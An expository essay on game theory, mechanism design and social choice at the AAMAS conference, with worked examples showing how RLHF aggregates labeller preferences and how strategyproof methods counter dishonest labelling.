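# Game theory, mechanism design and computational social choice at the AAMAS conference, and their use in AI alignment

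## The AAMAS conference and its economic area

The International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS) is the main annual research conference on agents and their interactions. Agents are people or programs that choose actions to pursue their own goals. One of the conference's largest areas, Game Theory and Economic Paradigms (GTEP), covers games, auctions, voting and fair division. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, have drawn on this work to propose combining many people's preferences by explicit rules, making honest reporting the best strategy, and designing institutions for AI agents.

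A non-profit, the International Foundation for Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (IFAAMAS), runs the AAMAS conference, which started in Bologna in 2002. IFAAMAS's *Welcome Message from the Chairs* (2026) lists the three meetings that merged to form the conference: the International Conference on Autonomous Agents (AGENTS), the International Conference on Multi-Agent Systems (ICMAS) and the International Workshop on Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages (ATAL).

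Maria Gini recalled in *Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems* (2021), by Endriss, Nowé and colleagues, that the merger joined the AGENTS community, which built complete systems, with the distributed AI community, which leaned towards theory. Gini said that merging kept the field from splitting into many small conferences. Victor Lesser, in the same article, was less sure that the merger had worked. Lesser asked whether researchers in one sub-discipline even know the important results of the others, and warned that the field could still fracture.

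### Why agent researchers turned to economics

In early work on distributed AI, several programs worked on one shared problem, and a single designer could tell each program how to behave. Rosenschein calls such programs "benevolent agents" in *Early Research in Multiagent Systems at Hebrew University*. A designer can't assume benevolence once the programs have different owners. The owner of a scheduling program has no reason to have it give up a convenient hour to somebody else's program or report truthfully which hours are free. Nobody can order the two programs to cooperate, so a designer can at most choose rules under which cooperation benefits each owner. Economists had been studying such rules for decades.

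Rosenschein says that "Deals Among Rational Agents", his 1985 paper with Michael Genesereth, was the first in AI to analyse interacting agents with game theory, and that his 1989 paper with Gilad Zlotkin was the first to use mechanism design. In 1991 Eithan Ephrati and Rosenschein borrowed the Clarke tax, under which a participant whose report changes the group's decision pays for the loss this causes the others.

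*Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (Parkes and Wellman, 2015) describes AI research as an attempt to construct a synthetic *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. If that is right, the theory might fit programs better than it fits people. Language models learn from human writing, though, so it is much less clear that they are agents of this kind.

### Games, mechanisms and voting rules

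In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies open to each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a combination in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Suppose two network companies each use a program to decide whether to carry the other's traffic. Each company earns 3 if both carry and 1 if both refuse. If only one carries, it earns 0 and the other earns 4. Each company earns 1 more by refusing, whether the other carries (4 instead of 3) or refuses (1 instead of 0). The only Nash equilibrium is therefore mutual refusal, although both companies would prefer mutual carrying.

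A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what participants report or do into an outcome, sometimes with payments. For example, a regulator could change the game above by fining every refusal 2. Refusing would then earn 2 where carrying earns 3, or −1 where carrying earns 0, so both programs would carry.

That regulator knew the payoffs, but a designer usually has to ask participants for them, and participants may lie. A mechanism is incentive-compatible if honest reporting is each participant's best choice, given stated assumptions about the others. The strongest form of this is strategyproofness, which means that no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. The textbook example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidders' own bids determine whether they win but not what they pay, so they can do no better than to bid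 what the item is worth to them.

A voting rule maps individual rankings or comparisons to a collective choice or ranking. Reasonable rules can give different results for the same ballots. Suppose four of nine voters rank A above B above C, three rank B above C above A, and two rank C above B above A. A wins if only first choices are counted, yet five of the nine voters put A last, and B would beat either rival head to head.

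In game theory, the rules are given and the task is to predict behaviour under them. In mechanism design, the task is to find rules that produce the behaviour or outcome the designer wants. In social choice, it is to work out what a good collective decision would be, which in the example means whether A or B ought to win. The computational version of each field also covers whether a computer can find the answer in reasonable time. For example, one well-known voting rule picks the ranking that disagrees least with the ballots. With twenty options there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible rankings, and the search is NP-hard, which means that a fast method that always worked would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which no fast method is known.

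### The size of the area, and its neighbours

For 2026, IFAAMAS counted 285 submissions to GTEP, more than to any other area except learning, which had 385. It accepted about 24% of the GTEP submissions as full papers. Across the main track, the programme committee reviewed 1,359 submissions and accepted 338 as full papers and 193 as extended abstracts. The counts by area are approximate and add up to 1,541, more than the number reviewed, so dividing 285 by 1,359 would overstate GTEP's share.

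GTEP is a fairly new label. IFAAMAS's *Welcome Message from the Chairs* (2024) listed two areas, one for markets, auctions and non-cooperative games (87 submissions) and one for social choice and cooperative games (110). The single area appears in IFAAMAS's *Welcome Message from the Chairs* (2025). Adding together the submissions to the two older areas makes the yearly figures roughly comparable.

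| Year | Submissions in the economic area(s) | Share of all submissions counted by area | Accepted as full papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 241 (markets 106, social choice 135) | 25% | 24% and 33% |
| 2024 | 197 (markets 87, social choice 110) | 23% | 19% and 39% |
| 2025 | 208 | 22% | 35% |
| 2026 | 285 | 18% | 24% |

The area has grown since 2023, but the rest of the conference has grown faster. These figures should be read with some caution because, according to IFAAMAS's *Welcome Message from the Chairs* (2023), many papers span two or more areas and the authors' choice of one may be "somewhat arbitrary".

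Part of the faster growth comes from a new area, Generative and Agentic AI (GAAI), which drew 191 submissions in 2026, its first year. The GAAI topics listed in AAMAS's call for papers, *Main Track*, include value alignment, the safety of language models, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's comparisons of its outputs. GTEP's topic list includes auctions, bargaining, voting, matching and coalition formation, but not RLHF or alignment.

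Institutions, meaning lasting sets of rules, roles and sanctions that govern how agents interact, belong to a third area called Coordination, Organizations, Institutions, Norms, and Ethics (COINE). It is small, with 53 submissions in 2026. The conference therefore puts voting, RLHF and institutions in three separate areas, which gives some support to Lesser's worry. A researcher who wants to apply voting theory to RLHF has to choose between reviewers who know voting theory and reviewers who know RLHF.

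### What the area publishes

The proceedings of the Detroit meeting, IFAAMAS's *24th International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems* (2025), do not sort papers by area, but a paper's area is usually clear from its title. Fair division is a large group, with about a dozen full papers. Several of their titles contain "EFX", short for "envy-free up to any good". An allocation of indivisible items is EFX if no agent would prefer another agent's bundle after any single item was removed from it.

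Committee elections are another regular topic. Kalayci, Liu and Kempe's "Full Proportional Justified Representation" belongs to a line of work on what a group of voters can fairly demand. In the basic version of this demand, *n* voters elect a committee of *k* members, and each voter approves some of the candidates. If at least *n/k* voters approve the same candidate, the committee must include someone approved by at least one of those voters.

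Other papers study two-sided matching markets, such as those between workers and employers, or hedonic games, in which agents form groups and each agent cares only about who else is in its group. Many others are about computing equilibria.

Little of this work concerns language models. "Game of Thoughts", by Kempinski and colleagues, applies iterative reasoning with language models to game-theoretic problems, and Deng, Wang and Savani translate descriptions in ordinary language into formal games. One full paper, "FedRLHF", has RLHF in its title, and it is about privacy and personalisation. Two of the extended abstracts, one by Vallinder and Hughes and the other by Willis, Du and Leibo, are about whether groups of language-model agents learn to cooperate.

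Papers in this area typically present a theorem or an algorithm about abstract voters, bidders or claimants. Such a result holds for anyone who meets its assumptions, including people who rate a chatbot's answers. The 2025 papers mostly do not examine whether those people meet them.

### Researchers and awards

The 2026 Influential Paper Awards are a fair guide to the area's origins. IFAAMAS's *Awards* (2026) lists two winners. One is Rosenschein and Zlotkin's book *Rules of Encounter* (1994), which helped establish game theory and mechanism design as tools for designing the protocols agents use to interact. The other is a set of three 2003 papers on learning in games: "Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games" by Junling Hu and Michael Wellman, "Correlated-Q Learning" by Amy Greenwald and Keith Hall, and a paper on no-regret learning by Greenwald and Amir Jafari.

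The first two of these papers extend Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a running estimate of the long-run payoff of each action in each situation. When several programs learn side by side, the payoff also depends on what the others do, so player *i* needs an estimate for every joint action *a* in every situation *s*. After each step the player corrects it:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α) Qᵢ(s, a) + α [rᵢ + γ Vᵢ(s′)]

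Here rᵢ is the payoff just received, s′ the next situation, α the speed of learning and γ the weight on the future. The two algorithms differ in how they calculate Vᵢ(s′), the value of arriving at s′. Hu and Wellman treat the current estimates at s′ as the payoffs of a game and use player *i*'s payoff at a Nash equilibrium of that game. Greenwald and Hall instead use a correlated equilibrium, where a trusted device draws a joint plan at random and shows each player only its own part, and no player gains by deviating. Linear programming, a standard and fast technique, finds a correlated equilibrium of such a game, while Nash equilibria are much harder to find in general.

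Greenwald and Jafari's paper connects equilibria with no-regret learners, which in the long run do about as well as if they had known the best fixed action from the start. According to *Amy Greenwald Receives an IFAAMAS Influential Paper Award* (2026), published by her own department, Brown CS, correlated-Q and Nash-Q set the stage for today's multi-agent reinforcement learning with deep networks.

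None of the four works first appeared at AAMAS. MIT Press published the book, and the papers appeared at a machine learning conference, in a machine learning journal and in a volume on learning theory. IFAAMAS honours them as the work of its community, and much of the alignment research is likely to have the same looser link to AAMAS.

IFAAMAS's *ACM SIGAI Autonomous Agents Research Award*, a list of winners of the field's main individual prize, includes many people from the economic side. Tuomas Sandholm (2001), who is listed first, works on solving large games. His 2025 paper with Carlos Martin approximates equilibria by reducing exploitability, roughly the amount that players could still gain by deviating. Rosenschein won the prize in 2013 and Wellman in 2014.

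David Parkes (2017) works on mechanism design and, increasingly, on combining it with deep learning. Parkes and Milind Tambe supervised Tonghan Wang's prize-winning thesis on that subject. Vincent Conitzer (2021) has worked on games and voting. In 2025, Conitzer published a paper with Kovařík, Sauerberg and Hammond on games in which one player can simulate another, which is rare among people but quite natural among programs.

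Edith Elkind (2023) works on voting and fair division. Her keynote at the 2023 conference, listed in researchr's *ATAL 2023* (2023), was about proportionality in elections with several winners.

Several social choice researchers who are not on that list have also shaped the area. Ariel Procaccia, who works on voting and fair division, won the IFAAMAS dissertation award for 2008. Ulle Endriss, of the University of Amsterdam, works on voting and on combining judgements, and was one of two programme chairs in 2021. AAMAS's *Area Chairs* lists Jérôme Lang and Kate Larson as the chairs for social choice and cooperative games that year. Lang later co-supervised Théo Delemazure's thesis on more expressive ballots.

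Larson has since moved closest to current AI. "Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents", by Marc Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, uses a method from voting theory to rank AI agents. It won the best paper award at AAMAS 2025 (AIhub, *Congratulations to the AAMAS2025 best paper, best demo and distinguished dissertation award*, 2025). In 2026 Larson was an area chair for GAAI rather than GTEP.

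### Two workshop series

The area has had its own annual workshop at the conference, the Games, Agents, and Incentives Workshop (GAIW), since 2019. According to GAIW's *About the Games, Agents, and Incentives Workshop*, it merged three older workshops on cooperative games, electronic commerce between agents, and computational social choice beyond the worst case. The eighth edition, in Paphos in May 2026, drew more than 100 of the conference's more than 950 participants (AAMAS, 2026). GAIW's organisers say that 12 of 18 winners of the IFAAMAS dissertation award worked at the intersection of AI and economics. They have an interest in a generous count, but the winners they count include Conitzer, Procaccia and Noam Brown. The workshop's topic list now includes "agentic AI systems" and "incentives in machine learning" as well as auctions and fair division.

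The Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety series is much closer to alignment and has no fixed venue. Its own page, SC4AI, lists its first four meetings: Berkeley in December 2023, the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI) in October 2024, AAMAS in May 2025, and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) conference in Paris in February 2026. Conitzer organised the AAMAS meeting with Jobst Heitzig, Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit. The topics in SC4AI's *Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety 2025* (2025) include reinforcement learning from collective human feedback, democratic input to AI systems, and mechanism design for cooperation between humans and AI.

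## Combining the preferences of many people

Majority voting works well with two options, but with three it can fail to produce a ranking. Suppose one voter ranks A above B above C, another ranks B above C above A, and the last ranks C above A above B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever option a rule picks, two of the three voters prefer the same alternative. This example therefore has no Condorcet winner, which is an option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote.

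Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. Arrow's theorem is about rules that turn every possible combination of individual rankings, over at least three options, into a collective ranking that is complete and free of cycles. Arrow asked for two further properties:

- Unanimity: if every voter strictly prefers X to Y, the collective ranking puts X strictly above Y.
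- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of X and Y depends only on how each voter orders X and Y.

With finitely many voters, the only rules that meet all of these conditions are dictatorships, in which the collective ranking always follows the same voter's strict preferences. As Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, the usual response is to weaken independence. Many rules are then possible, and the theorem doesn't determine which to use.

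### RLHF as a voting rule

In the standard form of RLHF, developers show a person, called a labeller, two answers to the same prompt, and the labeller picks the better one. The developers pool the comparisons from all labellers and use them to fit a reward model, a program that gives every output a score. They then train the language model to produce outputs with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

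Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a labeller prefers output y to output z depends only on the difference between their scores r:

P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The model treats disagreement between labellers as noise around one shared set of scores. If labellers disagree because they hold different values, fitting the model still combines their conflicting preferences into a single set of scores.

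The rule by which it settles them is an old one. Suppose the developers sample all pairs equally often and each output can have any score. At the best fit, no small change to any single score improves the predictions. Setting the derivative for each output y to zero gives:

average over z of P(y preferred to z) = average over z of the share of labellers who prefer y to z

The right-hand side is y's average win rate, which is proportional to its Borda count. The Borda count gives an option one point for each option ranked below it on each ballot. The left-hand side is the win rate that the scores predict, and an output with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate. The scores therefore rank the outputs by Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey in SIGecom Exchanges, traces the underlying identity to a 1929 paper by Ernst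 Zermelo.

If 51% of labellers rank A above B above C, and the other 49% rank B above C above A, then A is the Condorcet winner because 51% prefer it to each rival. But B gets the highest score because it has the highest average win rate, 0.745 (0.49 against A and 1 against C), compared with 0.51 for A and 0.245 for C. Solving the equations with A's score fixed at 0 gives B a score of about 0.71 and C about −0.80.

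| Comparison | Labellers who prefer the first | Predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| B against A | 49% | 67% |
| A against C | 51% | 69% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted scores reproduce every average win rate exactly but predict the wrong winner between A and B. The result also violates independence, because A would have won if the developers had left out C, even though no labeller's view of A and B would have changed.

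Whether B's victory is a fault is debatable. B is everybody's first or second choice, while 49% put A last, so B looks like a sensible compromise. Halpern and colleagues say that Borda generally rewards broadly acceptable answers and marks down polarising ones. The classic criticism is that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones. I find it hard to call either choice wrong from the rankings alone, because they don't show how much people care.

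The scores also depend on which outputs happen to be in the sample, which is a clearer defect. Language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer, and adding near-copies can change the scores of all the other outputs. According to Halpern and colleagues, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang address this by giving less weight to outputs that are similar to many others. This works, but someone has to decide how to measure the distance between two answers.

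### How much welfare a rule can lose

Strength of preference can matter more than the number of votes. Suppose 51 people value A at 0.51 and B at 0.49, while 49 people value A at 0 and B at 1. The majority picks A, although its total value is 26.0 and B's is 74.0. The same votes could come from 51 people who strongly prefer A and 49 who barely prefer B, in which case A would be much better.

Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced a measure of this problem in 2006, at a workshop on cooperative information agents. The distortion of a voting rule is the worst-case ratio of the total welfare from the best option to the total welfare from the option the rule picks. When people always vote for the option they value more, distortion can be high, and it is infinite for the Borda rule.

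Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, get better results by assuming that each person's choices are noisy. Each person assigns every output a value between 0 and 1 and chooses by an individual Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of picking an output depends on the difference in values multiplied by a parameter β. With β = 5, a person picks the output they value more 99% of the time if the values are 1 and 0, but only 62% of the time if the values differ by 0.1. Because of this noise, people's choices give some information about how much they care.

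It doesn't carry enough. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is about 2.5 for β = 5 and close to β/2 when β is large. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which a small minority values one output at 1 and the rest at 0, while the majority slightly values every output except that one. They choose the group sizes so that every comparison comes out at 50–50. The data then look like coin flips and can't reveal which output is special, even though its average value is higher than the others' by exactly the factor above.

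Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It searches for a probability distribution over outputs that no other distribution would beat on average in pairwise comparisons, and it does not fit scores. This distribution is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two language models compete to produce the output that people prefer. RLHF has higher distortion. Without the penalty for drifting, its distortion is at least about β for large β and at most the square of the bound (about 6.4 for β = 5).

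When training limits how far the model can drift from the original, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in β. In the proof, a large majority loves output c and slightly likes a, while a tiny minority loves b. Nearly all comparisons involve c. Because of the minority, b occasionally beats c, and a does so even less often, so b gets a higher score than a. If the original model almost never produces c, the limit on drift keeps c rare, so training mostly shifts the model between a and b, and it favors b. The proof requires comparisons that differ greatly from what the original model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the comparisons match the model's outputs, which matters because developers often draw the comparisons from the model itself.

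Real preferences may also cause much less distortion than the worst case. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-off group was only 1.28 under Nash learning. It fell to 1.08 under their own method, which can give different groups different answers and extends the worst-case guarantee to each group. These results may not carry over to contested moral questions, which are very different from a choice among four coffees.

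Asking each labeller for more comparisons may be the easiest improvement. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person, instead of one, are enough to recover the mix of preferences in a population under certain structural conditions. Developers could then try to maximise total welfare or pursue a more egalitarian goal.

### The argument that social choice should guide alignment

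Conitzer and colleagues published their position paper at a machine learning conference, ICML, after a workshop in the Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety series. Their argument has roughly this form:

1. Developers use human judgements to decide how AI systems behave, through either comparisons of outputs or a written list of principles.
2. People's judgements differ, and not only because of error.
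3. Training one system on differing judgements combines them, whether or not the developers choose a rule for doing so.
4. Social choice theory has long studied who should have a say, what to ask them, and how to combine the answers.
5. Using it would make systems fairer, more accurate on matters of fact, and more widely accepted.
6. Developers should therefore use it, and extend it where alignment raises new problems.

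The Borda result strongly supports the third premise, and I don't see a good way to deny the first two. The fifth is much less certain, because fairness and acceptance depend on which rule developers choose. Conitzer and colleagues themselves give an example with 23 voters in which three respectable rules each pick a different winner. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) agree that RLHF has poor guarantees but say it is still unclear what should replace it.

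Baum and Slavkovik (2025) object that aggregation hides moral commitments instead of replacing them. Somebody has to decide who counts as a voter, which options go on the ballot, and whether a strong preference counts for more than a weak one. A developer who claims only to have followed the vote has already made these decisions. I think the objection is right, and it defeats any claim that voting theory can make alignment morally neutral. But it applies at least as much to RLHF, where the developers may not know that they are using Borda count. Critics can at least examine an explicit rule and argue against it.

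### Axioms, and what reward models do to them

One way to choose between rules is to list axioms, properties that a rule is required to have. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, a paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS with Procaccia among its authors, test RLHF-style fitting against two of them:

- Pareto optimality: if every voter prefers X to Y, the fitted reward scores X above Y.
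- Pairwise majority consistency: if the head-to-head majorities form a ranking without cycles, and the reward model can express that ranking, the fitted reward produces it.

The 51–49 example breaks the second axiom, since the majorities give the order A, B, C and the fit gives B, A, C. Borda count satisfies Pareto optimality, but the Borda result assumes that every output can have any score. A real reward model calculates scores from features of the output, so that it can score outputs that were not in its training data. Ge and colleagues study the simplest case, a linear reward, where the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. They prove that a broad class of fitting methods, including Bradley–Terry, fails both axioms in this case. The fitted reward can rank Y above X even though every voter prefers X.

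*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026), first submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR, gives a small example that helps to explain this. A single labeller compares three outputs with two features each: a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.01, 0.01). The labeller weights the features 0.5 and 1, and so values a at 0.5, c at 0.005 and b at 0. A model is then fitted to these comparisons, using weights whose squares must add up to 1. Because a is far from the other two outputs, predicting its comparisons confidently improves the fit much more than ordering b and c correctly. Nearly all the weight therefore goes to the first feature, so c scores about −0.01 and ranks below b, even though the labeller prefers c.

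The limit on the weights is artificial when there is only one labeller, but disagreement among several labellers has a similar effect. Large weights produce confident predictions, which are penalised whenever some labellers disagree.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can still fail with more flexible reward models, namely polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer. Better data help more, since even linear rewards satisfy Pareto optimality if the differences between compared outputs have equal lengths and are spread evenly over all directions. Majority consistency still fails, though Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable here, because a group's view would prevail completely at 51% and lose completely at 49%.

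Some rules do satisfy both axioms. Ge and colleagues build one that fills the ranking from the top, preferring outputs with more head-to-head wins, and considers only rankings that a linear reward can express and that respect unanimous preferences. The rule also requires each voter's preferences to fit a linear reward. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) drops that assumption. It adds a separate correction to each output's score and finds the smallest total correction that satisfies the axioms. These corrections exist only for outputs in the data, so a developer can deploy only the linear part. When that part was trained to break the axioms less often, it had 16.12% fewer violations than a linear Bradley–Terry fit on one real dataset, but most of the violations remained.

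In "Theoretical tensions in RLHF", Xiao and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works despite these violations. Part of the answer is surely that the theorems show that failures can happen, not that they are common. Halpern and colleagues note that RLHF has done well on tasks where labellers largely agree. Unanimity among thousands of labellers is also rare, so a rule could seldom go against a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy reply that the voters could instead be a few principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. It would then be a serious failure if an answer that is worse on every principle got a higher reward.

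Developers may not be using Borda count. According to Halpern and colleagues, the developers of many prominent systems take a majority vote on each comparison before fitting, which they regard as removing noise. The fit then ranks outputs by how many head-to-head comparisons they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. In the 51–49 example, A has two wins, B has one and C has none, so taking the majority vote first changes the winner from B to A. Xiao and colleagues propose a similar change to the fitting method, and Nasipuri and colleagues report that it satisfies both axioms if each output can be given any score.

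### Proportional influence

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) proposes that a model should give each answer with a probability at least roughly proportional to the share of people who rank it first. RLHF and Nash learning both fail to meet this standard. If 51% of labellers prefer one of two answers and 49% prefer the other, both methods produce a model that always gives the majority's answer, which leaves nearly half the labellers without their first choice.

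Picking a labeller at random and giving that person's favourite answer would be exactly proportional. The number of people who rank each option first can't be worked out from pairwise comparisons, because different populations can produce identical comparison data. But the comparisons do put an upper limit on each option's share of first choices. Everyone who ranks an option first votes for it in every comparison, so that share can't exceed the option's worst head-to-head result. Kim and colleagues set each option's probability in proportion to its limit. In the 51–49 example the limits are 0.51 for A, 0.49 for B and 0 for C, so the method recovers the true shares. It is usually less accurate with more options in contention.

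No method can satisfy this proportionality axiom and also always choose the Condorcet winner. Kim and colleagues tested their proportional method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF's choices beat a randomly chosen film 78% of the time, but RLHF gave some people's favourites no chance of being chosen. The proportional method's choices beat a random film only 60% of the time, but it gave every film a probability of at least 0.49 times its share of first choices. The differences were much smaller in tests on a small language model with a standard set of prompts.

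I would want this property only for some questions. On a contested political question, varying the answer is reasonable, because it would be bad for a model to always give millions of people the answer that 51% favour. On a medical question, a model should not have a 5% chance of giving an answer just because 5% of people favour it. The method also counts only first choices, so it ignores the broad acceptability that made B attractive. As with the other results here, whether it reflects people's views depends on labellers reporting honestly.

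### Ranking AI agents

The same questions arise when the options are AI systems. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, has ranked language models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Gölz and colleagues point out that their distortion results for RLHF therefore apply to the leaderboard, and that the results can depend heavily on which models it pairs up.

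Soft Condorcet Optimization, the AAMAS 2025 method by Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, treats evaluation results as votes and looks for agent scores that mispredict as few votes as possible. An agent that beats every other head to head comes first. Elo ratings, the system used in chess, don't guarantee this. In the 51–49 example, the ranking with the fewest wrong predictions is A, B, C.

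## Making honest reporting the best strategy

Every rule in the previous section depends on the preferences people report. If a false report gets someone a better result, they may give one, and the rule then combines preferences they don't hold. Mechanism designers look for rules under which nobody gets a better result by lying.

### Second-price auctions and the revelation principle

Suppose three bidders value a painting at 10, 7 and 4 in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid honestly, the first bidder pays 7 and gains 3. Any other bid above 7 gives that bidder the same result, and with a bid below 7 the bidder loses the auction and gains nothing. The second and third bidders could win only by bidding more than 10, and would then pay 10, losing 3 and 6 respectively. The same reasoning holds for any values and any bids by the others, so the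 auction is strategyproof.

If winners paid their own bids, honest bidders would gain nothing, so bidders would bid less than their values. With three bidders whose values are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a known maximum, the equilibrium is for each to bid two-thirds of their value. The auctioneer could instead ask bidders for their values and bid two-thirds of the reported value on each bidder's behalf. Each bidder would then do best to report honestly if the others did, because the auctioneer would already be making the bid that the bidder would have chosen.

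This trick works in general and is called the revelation principle. Any outcome that a mechanism produces in equilibrium can also be produced by a mechanism that asks participants for their private information and makes honest reporting an equilibrium. A designer can therefore consider only incentive-compatible mechanisms without missing any achievable outcome. The designer must know which equilibrium to imitate and must commit to using the reports only as announced. The new mechanism may also have dishonest equilibria.

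### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Honest reporting is harder to guarantee in voting. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that a deterministic voting rule that can elect any of three or more options is either a dictatorship or manipulable (not strategyproof), meaning that in some election a voter gains by casting a false ballot (recounted in Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026, *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*). The theorem assumes that voters may rank the options in any order and that no money changes hands.

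The Borda count, which standard RLHF implicitly uses, can be easy to manipulate. Suppose two labellers rank four answers B, A, C, D and a third ranks them A, B, C, D. B wins with 8 points to A's 7. If the third labeller instead reports A, C, D, B, then B drops to 6 points and A wins.

Designers usually respond to the theorem in one of three ways. They can charge participants for their influence, as auctions do. They can look for settings where people's preferences are structured so that the theorem doesn't apply. Or they can accept that a false ballot sometimes helps the voter who casts it, and choose a rule that makes such ballots hard to find.

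### Rules that are hard to manipulate

John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick started work on this last idea in 1989. They proved that finding a successful false ballot is NP-hard under a variant of the Copeland rule, and Bartholdi and James Orlin proved the same for the single transferable vote. These results depend on there being many options. With five options there are only 120 possible rankings, so a voter who knows the other ballots can try them all.

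Vincent Conitzer, Tuomas Sandholm and Jérôme Lang showed that manipulation can be hard even with three options, if a group of voters with different weights coordinates its votes. Under the veto rule, each person votes against one option, and the option with the least weight against it wins. A group that wants A to win has to split its votes between B and C so that both end up with more weight against them than A. In the tightest cases, this means dividing a list of numbers into two sets with equal sums, a well-known NP-hard problem.

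The NP-hardness of manipulation only means that some cases are hard, and at AAMAS 2006 Procaccia and Rosenschein argued that typical cases are not hard. They studied a simple greedy method for manipulating a class of scoring rules with a fixed number of options. Each manipulator ranks the favoured option first and the others in reverse order of their current scores. The method rarely failed, even on distributions of elections they had designed to be difficult. Elchanan Mossel and Miklós Rácz later proved that when rankings are random, any rule that isn't close to an unmanipulable one can be manipulated in a non-negligible share of elections.

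The NP-hardness proofs still stand. Some researchers had also derived exponential lower bounds from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. Those bounds lost their support in October 2026, when OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow describes in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026).

Complexity therefore seems to be weak protection against false ballots, especially from programs, which can run a greedy method with very little computation. The protection is even weaker under the Borda rule, since Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick showed that a greedy method always finds a successful false ballot for a single voter if one exists.

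### Honest labelling in RLHF

Averaging people's reports can give them a reason to exaggerate. Suppose five labellers want a model's caution set at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. If the developers use the mean, honest reports give 5. The labeller who wants 8 can raise the result to 5.4 by reporting 10. The others can exaggerate too. One stable outcome is reports of 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10, where no labeller can move the result closer to the level they want by changing only their own report. The mean is still 5, but four of the five reports are false.

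If the developers use the median, the labeller who wants 8 can't gain by misreporting. Reporting 10 leaves the result at 5, and only a report below 5 would change it, by moving it further from 8. This works because the preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each labeller has a favourite level and likes other levels less the further they are from it on either side.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to reward models. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, but the voting theory it uses is standard in AAMAS's economic area. Each of *k* labellers compares *n* pairs of outputs and values outputs by a weighted sum of *d* known features. A labeller can lie by answering as if their weights were different.

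Labellers can manipulate two existing methods for combining diverse preferences by misreporting their own. In one example, labeller 1 cares only about the first feature of an answer and labeller 2 only about the second. Answer *a* has features (0.5, 0.5) and answer *b* has (0.75, 0). Honest reports give *a* a total value of 1 and *b* 0.75, so a method that maximises the total picks *a*, which is worth 0.5 to labeller 1. If labeller 1 pretends to dislike the second feature by reporting weights of (1, −1), the reported total for *a* falls to 0.5. The method then picks *b*, which is worth 0.75 to labeller 1 and nothing to labeller 2. In the worst case, a single labeller who misreports can destroy almost all the welfare that training could have achieved.

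However, Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that with *k* labellers, any strategyproof method can do *k* times worse than the optimum, even with more data. For example, suppose each of five labellers values a personal favourite at 1, a shared compromise at 0.99 and everyone else's favourite at 0. The compromise has an average value of 0.99, but a strategyproof rule that always follows one labeller achieves only 0.2.

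Their own method therefore aims for approximate strategyproofness:

1. Estimate each labeller's weights separately, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median weight for each feature across labellers.
3. Choose the model that does best under the least favourable weights within those margins.

Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds are:

gain from lying ≤ κ √(d/n)

welfare lost ≤ √(d/k) + κ* k √(d/n)

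Here κ measures how poorly a labeller's comparisons cover all the models training could produce, and κ* measures how poorly the labellers' comparisons cover the best one. The gain from lying shrinks as each labeller makes more comparisons. But the last term grows with the number of labellers, so with ten times as many labellers, each must make a hundred times as many comparisons to keep it constant.

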